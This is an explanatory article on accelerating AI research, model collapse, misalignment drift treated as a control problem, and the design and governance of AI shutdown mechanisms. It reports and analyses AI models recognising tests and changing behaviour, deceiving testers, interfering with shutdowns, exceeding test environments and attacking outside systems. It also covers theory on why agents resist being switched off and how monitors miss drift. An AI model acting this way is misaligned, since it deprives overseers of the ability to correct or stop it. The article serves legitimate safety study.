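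Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its research AI carries out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of this work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues, who give March as the starting month, describe work that AI "leads" as work it completes with only high-level human supervision. AI does large parts of more than 90% of the work, either under close direction or more independently, but Anthropic found no category in which it operates fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

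How much automation speeds up research depends on how much work is left for people. If the 26% were a share of working time and AI did it instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, and research would be 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would be ten times as fast. Engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. It gives companies a growing incentive to automate whatever people still do. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the sessions could run up to five times as fast.

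Tests of AI agents working alone have given more modest results. The Decoder reports that METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Earlier work had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and AI agents had contributed little so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the observation that AI has so far made only the easiest improvements, and compares such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Chan and colleagues write that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at the company can complete in hours or days.

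The strongest and newest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, described by Pistillo and colleagues. METR found that AI was probably helping the company improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. However, well-specified tasks are those whose answers a program can check, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that such narrow abilities could accelerate without broader ones. A doubled rate also doesn't show whether the acceleration would continue without more chips.

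Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration has not been reached, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Pachocki and Clark, two of the co-authors, work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they have better information than outsiders but also a commercial interest in the answer. METR's note, written by two people with no such product to sell, takes a similar position. It finds none of the proposed bottlenecks convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

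### Models trained on model output

In July 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models get worse when they are trained on the output of earlier models, an effect they call model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next one on text the first had generated, and repeated this for several generations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

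Their simplest example uses a bell curve. Draw n points at random from a curve with variance σ², calculate the mean and variance of those points, and draw the next n points from a new curve with these values. Rare values far from the centre are easily missed, and the points also lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. The average variance after t generations is therefore

σ² (1 − 1/n)^t

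With 100 points per generation, half of the variance is gone after 69 generations and more than 99% after 500. The mean also wanders, typically ending about one original standard deviation from where it started. Correcting the variance formula for its bias only delays the collapse. The error accumulates because nothing in the loop compares the new curve with the original data, not because it amplifies itself as the lean of a falling broom does.

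Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers do not normally throw old data away. If each generation adds its points to all the earlier ones, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the total and shifts the mean by only 1/k as much as it would alone. The squared errors then add up to at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation. In the example with 100 points, the variance stays above 98% of its original value on average, and the mean ends only about 0.13 standard deviations away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form for linear regression, where the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each batch replaces the last. In their experiments with language models, too, accumulating the data prevented the collapse.

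A bounded error can still do harm. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed later in 2024 that in some models even a small share of generated data can prevent a larger training set from improving the result. The practical question is now more whether developers can tell good generated data from bad than whether collapse is inevitable. In mathematics and programming they often can, because a program can check the answer. Chan and colleagues describe how models in these fields learn from whether their own attempts succeed, so each round adds information that the previous model did not supply.

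This correction is slower and more expensive where checking takes a laboratory experiment, as in much of biology. The pressure to use generated data will probably increase anyway, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028.

### Goals that drift

The remaining loop concerns misalignment, the gap between the goals a system pursues and those its developers intended. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned system helps to train and test a more capable successor, passes on its faults, and leaves the developers unaware of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also acknowledges that fully automated self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control.

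The evidence for this loop is much thinner than for the other two. Pistillo and colleagues cite incidents in 2026 in which AI agents tried to break into government websites and other companies' systems. These incidents show that AI systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions, but not that such faults grow from one generation to the next, and nobody has measured a growth rate.

Some researchers proposed in 2025 to treat alignment as a problem of feedback control, in which developers correct errors as a system improves. Much earlier work had assumed that developers must give a system exactly the right goals before it starts to improve itself, because any error would grow afterwards. No launch angle is accurate enough to get a spacecraft to Mars, so engineers measure the craft's course and correct it on the way. For an AI system, the sensors would be tests of its behaviour and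 inspections of its internal workings, and the actuators would be further training or direct changes to the network. Unlike someone balancing a broom, developers could also pause after each generation and correct it before continuing.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. He sorts the possible controls into ten layers, from computer hardware to government policy, and illustrates how two of them interact with a small model:

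w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

The list w holds the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The correction u is the change developers make to the weights, and ξ is random noise from training. The score y could measure how often the system produces toxic text. It depends on the weights through the known list c, and v is now the measurement error. Given these equations, standard methods can calculate corrections that keep y close to a target.

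Perrier offers this only as a toy model, but it shows how much a controller can miss. A large network has billions of weights and y is a single number, so the controller cannot detect any change in w that leaves c·w the same. The weights could drift in billions of directions while the score stayed on target. More tests would cover more directions. Control theory also has methods for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, but they require a model of how the hidden quantity affects the measurements, and nobody has one for a system's goals.

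Critics object that developers have neither a reliable measurement of alignment nor a precise set-point to steer toward. If they had both, they could train the system directly on the measurement and would hardly need control theory. If the measurement is faulty, feedback steers the system to the wrong place. Suppose that developers remove half of the misalignment they measure in each generation, and that whatever remains grows by 20% as the next system inherits it. Suppose also that their tests read zero when the true misalignment is b. Then the misalignment d changes by the rule

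d(next) = 1.2 [d − 0.5(d − b)] = 0.6d + 0.6b

and settles at 1.5b. This loop is stable, but it holds the system at a fault larger than the one the tests overlook. If a system learned to recognise the tests and pass them whatever its goals were, the measured misalignment would be zero and the corrections would stop. The true misalignment would then grow by 20% per generation and be six times as large after ten.

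A thermometer can misread the water in a tank, but an AI model could realistically learn to deceive the people testing it. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

Human reviewers are a limited second check, and they are not independent sensors when they see mainly what the system presents. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. In a recent trial, 86% of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour.

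Some critics also doubt that drift is the main danger. They think the first system powerful enough to matter may already have the wrong goals and cooperate only because it is too weak to do otherwise. A controller that kept that system's successors close to the original would then preserve the wrong goals.

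## Designing a shutdown for AI systems

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), Norbert Wiener compared people who supervise fast machines to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. They may understand the machine well and still lose control of it, because it finishes before they can react. Wiener advised people to be quite sure of a machine's purpose before starting it if nobody could interrupt it in time. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmers' intentions. That does not answer the point about speed, because a machine without a will can still fail before anyone can stop it, as the reactor at T2 Laboratories did when it burst ten minutes after the first call about its cooling.

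A chemical engineer who cannot be sure of a process adds a shutdown, and an AI developer can try to follow the same design steps. Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a model connected to programs that let it act) to read suppliers' invoices and pay them. The agent sends one payment every two seconds.

### Listing the unsafe actions

The first step, hazard analysis, has a direct equivalent for AI systems. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt STPA, the method that looks for commands that would be dangerous in particular circumstances. They argue that older methods suit systems that behave predictably, do not learn, and have explicitly programmed goals, but AI systems may have none of these properties. An AI system can also be both a controller and a controlled process, like the invoice agent, which controls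 the payments under the control of the company's staff.

An analyst would look for conditions that make the command "pay" unsafe, such as an invoice with new bank details that nobody has confirmed with the supplier. The agent might pay a forged invoice of this kind even if every part of the system works as designed. To prevent this, the company can have its banking software refuse any payment to an unconfirmed account, whatever the agent requests.

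This works because the agent has few possible commands. If the company gave it a web browser and the ability to write and run programs, no analyst could list everything it might do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy a task needs, then to examine the tools, networks and services the agent can reach, and to grant access only to those the task requires. A shorter list of permissions also makes the hazard analysis more complete.

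Barrett and colleagues study only a simple control loop in operation. Their work does not yet cover several agents working together or systems that change their own training, and they leave open whether the method could be applied to AI more capable than people.

### The trip signal and the time budget

A reactor's designer measures temperature because heat does the damage. No instrument measures whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, so its designer has to trigger the shutdown from its actions, such as a connection to a forbidden address or a request for wider permissions. But a harmful sequence may consist of actions that each look harmless. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people stop machines, cites an experiment in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. For an agent that takes a step every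 five seconds, that is about 18 seconds of warning. A program can act in that time, but a person who has to read the log first probably cannot.

Companies often want a person to confirm an alarm anyway. An opinion article in Gulf News describes OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts: staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The default is sensible, because doubt leads to a stop. Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on the growth rate. Imagine agents that can start further agents, so that a fault doubles their number every five minutes. If the alarm sounds at 10 agents and serious harm begins at 1,000, the time available is

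5 × log₂(1,000/10) ≈ 33 minutes

A 30-minute wait leaves three minutes for the rest of the response. If the number of agents doubled every four minutes, harm would begin after 27 minutes, before the wait was over. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a measured growth rate from which a developer could calculate how much time is really available. A designer can instead cap the number of agents, or the money they can spend in an hour, so that the response would finish before harm began even in the worst case.

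An automatic trip is faster than a manual one but causes more false alarms. If a service handles a million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, there will be 1,000 false alarms a day. Shutting down the whole service each time would be impractical, but it would be tolerable to suspend one agent's permission to pay until someone has checked the flagged invoice.

### The part that carries out the stop

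In a chemical plant, the final element is a valve or a breaker. Perez finds the equivalent for an AI system by distinguishing the model from the program around it. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, which the surrounding program carries out using the account's password. That program is ordinary software. The company can close the account or cut the connection so that the model's output has no effect.

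Ordinary software can still fail to stop. Many programs for running agents have controls labelled pause, cancel or timeout. Khan (2026) points out in *Stop Means Stop* that these names imply that no restricted action will go through while the control is in force. Khan tested six widely used programs and found that none fully ensured this. A developer therefore needs to check what actually happens at the bank when a control is used.

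Stopping an agent also does not recall the payments it has already sent. If the company takes 30 seconds to cut off the invoice agent, 15 more payments go out in that time, and earlier ones may be waiting in the bank's queue. Gulf News gives a similar example and notes that, under the NCSC's advice, operators may have to restrict the agent's network access and disconnect it from the computers that run the model, as well as halt its own processes. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* quotes the agency describing this as the ability to "pull the plug".

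*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible interventions at many levels, from chips and data centres up to networks and software. Each can be narrow or broad. A network operator could block one address or cut the connections among many, and a data centre could disconnect one chip or the whole building. The company that controls a given level may not be the one that developed the model. Stopping a criminal who is misusing a commercial service might only require blocking an account, whereas stopping an agent that has left its developer's systems unnoticed could require several companies to act together.

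The strongest objection to relying on any one of these switches is that a model can be copied. A provider can stop the model on its own computers, but not a copy that someone else runs. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that people would have to find every copy, including those on phones and laptops, before they could shut an AI down. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can be confident of finding them all. If the model runs only in a few large data centres and nobody has copied the weights, the final element works much more like a breaker. A developer therefore largely determines whether a shutdown is possible when it decides how to release the model.

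### Learning to avoid interruptions

Some models have interfered with shutdowns in controlled tests, and in 2026 agents from leading developers went beyond the limits of their test environments. A shutdown mechanism for such systems has to be more independent of the system it controls than a reactor's does, because an agent, unlike a reactor, can learn how the mechanism works and interfere with it. Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by designing agents that have no reason to resist shutdown.

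Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong gave the first detailed treatment of interruption for learning agents in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In one of their examples, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person interrupts the robot and brings it in. If a fetched box earns 1, sorting earns 0.6 and an interrupted trip earns nothing, then going out earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from these averages will stay indoors. Its owners wanted to protect it from rain, but by interrupting it they have taught it to avoid being interrupted.

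Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Many learning programs keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, and two common methods use different targets:

Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + the largest Q(s′, a) over all actions a

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the robot's next action. At the warehouse door, the robot can fetch a box, worth 1, or turn back, worth 0. An interruption makes it turn back. Sarsa treats the forced turn as the robot's own next action, so its estimate for going to the door settles at 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. Q-learning uses the best action available at the door even when the robot is forced to turn back, so its estimate stays at 1 and the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning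 has this property, which they call safe interruptibility, and showed how to modify Sarsa to have it too.

The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and it covers only what the agent learns in the long run. It also assumes that an interruption replaces the agent's action. If someone instead cuts the robot's power while it is reaching for a box, the robot has still chosen to fetch but gets nothing. When this happens half the time, Q-learning also lowers the value of fetching to 0.5 and keeps the robot indoors. Interruptions are harder to handle with several agents, because interrupting one changes what the others experience. El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed that agents discard what they observe during interrupted steps.

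Developers usually train today's language-model agents with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions the agent actually took. The result for Q-learning therefore doesn't cover them. Even where it applies, the result shows only that interruptions don't bias what the agent learns, not that an agent that can plan ahead has any reason to leave its off switch alone.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell looked for a reason for a robot to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. The robot is unsure of U, but the person knows it and allows the action only if U is positive. Letting the person decide is then worth the average of max(U, 0) over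 the robot's beliefs about U, which is never less than the expected value of acting at once or switching off.

For example, suppose the action is worth 10 if the robot has understood the person correctly and −20 if it has not, and the robot believes it is right with probability 0.7. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Letting the person decide whether to switch the robot off is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 more, because the person blocks the action when the robot has misunderstood.

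The gain shrinks if the person makes mistakes. With a probability ε of choosing wrongly in either case, waiting is worth 7 − 13ε, and it beats acting at once only while ε is below 46%. A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes:

| Robot's confidence that it is right | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a person who never errs | Error rate above which the robot prefers to act |
|---|---|---|---|
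| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what people want gains nothing from asking them, and it will prefer to act if the person might err or if waiting has any drawback. Critics see this as the main weakness of the approach, since an agent that keeps learning about people's wishes will become more certain. This does little harm if the agent is also right, but Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that an agent programmed with a wrong model of people's preferences can become confident in an error and disregard the off switch. A later version of the game by Garber and colleagues (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. If the robot has information that the person lacks, its best strategy can be to avoid being switched off, even when both want the same outcome and the person reasons perfectly.

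Perez summarises three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, according to which agents that meet fairly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so. The patience that makes an agent useful on long tasks can increase this incentive. A penalty for resisting does not remove it, because an agent that loses 1,000 points for disobeying will still disobey for a task worth 1,001. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, so a designer must rank the stop command above every other goal instead of adding it to the score.

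Vincent Conitzer proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. While it is too weak to defeat its containment, it cannot reach that goal and does useful work as its next-best option. Once it can defeat its containment, it shuts itself down. The process would be self-limiting in the sense used for reactors, but it helps only if developers then stop building stronger systems. All these results concern idealised agents, and nobody can yet show that a large trained model has the goals a proof requires. Perez concludes that shutdown must rely on controls the agent cannot alter or bypass.

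### Independence and the safe state

The NCSC took the same view in its August advice. Infosecurity Magazine reports that organisations should not rely solely on safeguards built into the model, should run the agent separately from the model and supporting systems where possible, and should give each agent its own identity with short-lived credentials. If the invoice agent's permission to pay expires every ten minutes unless a separate system renews it, payments stop within ten minutes of losing contact with that system. Robinson's track circuit worked in a similar way, because it needed a current to show "all clear".

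Hidden connections can weaken the safeguards on an AI system, as they did at Fukushima. An agent with administrator rights over a company's cloud account might be able to change its own monitor if both run in that account. A second model that checks the agent's work is a weaker safeguard if it has the same training and is likely to miss the same forgeries.

The next step is to choose a safe state to leave the system in. For a chatbot that answers questions about films, that state is simply off. Switching off the invoice agent is harder, because if it stops between sending a payment and recording it, it could pay twice after a restart. A controlled stop would let the agent finish the current payment first, with a separate timer to cut the connection if that takes too long. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez points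 out that it does not define that state.

Other services may also depend on the model. ITPro quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that workflows could fail overnight if a model became unavailable, and that a shutdown switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too readily or without clear standards. Smaller companies may be more exposed, since they often rely on the same few models. The Indian Express (2026) raises the same concern about power grids and financial systems. A hospital that used a model to sort emergency calls would need a fail-operational arrangement, such as a simpler program or enough staff to take over. Developers cannot provide this for every customer, so an organisation that builds an essential service on a model has to plan for losing that model.

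### Testing the shutdown

Engineers can estimate a valve's integrity level from the failure records of similar valves. AI shutdowns have no comparable records, and many organisations have not tested theirs. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, and its respondents may not be typical, but even half that share would be high among chemical plants.

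An AI shutdown could be cheaper to test than one in a plant. A company can run a copy of the invoice agent against a dummy bank, trigger the stop at random moments every night, and count the payments that still arrive. Within a year it would have hundreds of results, compared with one for an operator who tests a valve annually. These drills provide good evidence about passwords, queues and network connections, which behave the same way every time, but weaker evidence about the model, which may behave differently if it detects a test.

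### Who has stopped AI systems so far

A shutdown that works still needs someone with the authority to use it. Perez examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms to find out what, if anything, had stopped the system:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
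| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The 80% figure in the first row is the share of incidents in which no stop occurred, although Financial Express reported it as the share that "had no usable stop". In some of these incidents the harm was over at once, as in a car crash, and withdrawing the system later did not count as a stop. The two AI models that classified the incidents agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez changed the result in 5 of 24 cases where the models had agreed.

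The feasibility finding also changed between versions of the study. Financial Express described a September version in which four out of five cases without a usable stop lacked a legal means rather than a technical one. The October version distinguishes between kinds of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, someone usually could intervene but had no clear authority to do so. For physical harm and autonomous agents, the technical means were mostly missing, so a law that only gave officials the power to order a stop would not have been enough.

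The clearest official stop of an AI system in 2026 used a law written for another purpose. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The final element worked, but it cut off many more users than the order required. Anthropic considered it a false trip, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. That month OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, under protest, after a government request based on voluntary agreements.

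The companies made the later pauses themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped training aimed at deploying its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After a further incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused the remaining training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported. These pauses show that a developer can stop expensive work, but each followed a problem. Perez found no American AI law under which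 an official could have ordered a running system to halt.

### Proposals for a public switch

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in late July. It would require developers of the most advanced models to build a way to throttle, suspend or shut down those models, and The Indian Express reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. The bill had stalled by 20 September. ITPro describes two related proposals, one for federal standards on controlling agents and one for an "emergency button". The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill for such a button on 16 September, and Feldgoise and colleagues still described such switches as proposals on 12 November.

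In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required large AI developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived the idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order did not require any company to install a switch. It asked for recommendations by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also cover outside evaluators and the reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a system.

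Newsom released the results on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI, which would act on the growth rate as well as the final element. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue "real shutdown authority".

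Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would operate AI shutdown switches, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified. Finding the right switch can also take longer than operating it. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those days, an official with full legal power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to contact.

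Attackers could also misuse a shutdown switch. The Indian Express mentions that hackers might take over the mechanism, and Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. Requiring two officials to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder, but like a two-out-of-two trip, it would also make a missed emergency more likely. A better arrangement is to let many people suspend a single agent, where a mistake does little harm, and to require stronger evidence and stronger proof of identity before anyone stops a service that millions use.

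Someone must also decide when the system may start again. Anthropic restored access to its two models in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter against the demonstrated bypass. After Salem, the NRC made every plant analyse an unplanned shutdown before restarting. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other rules on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none of those seven fully explains when a stopped system may resume.
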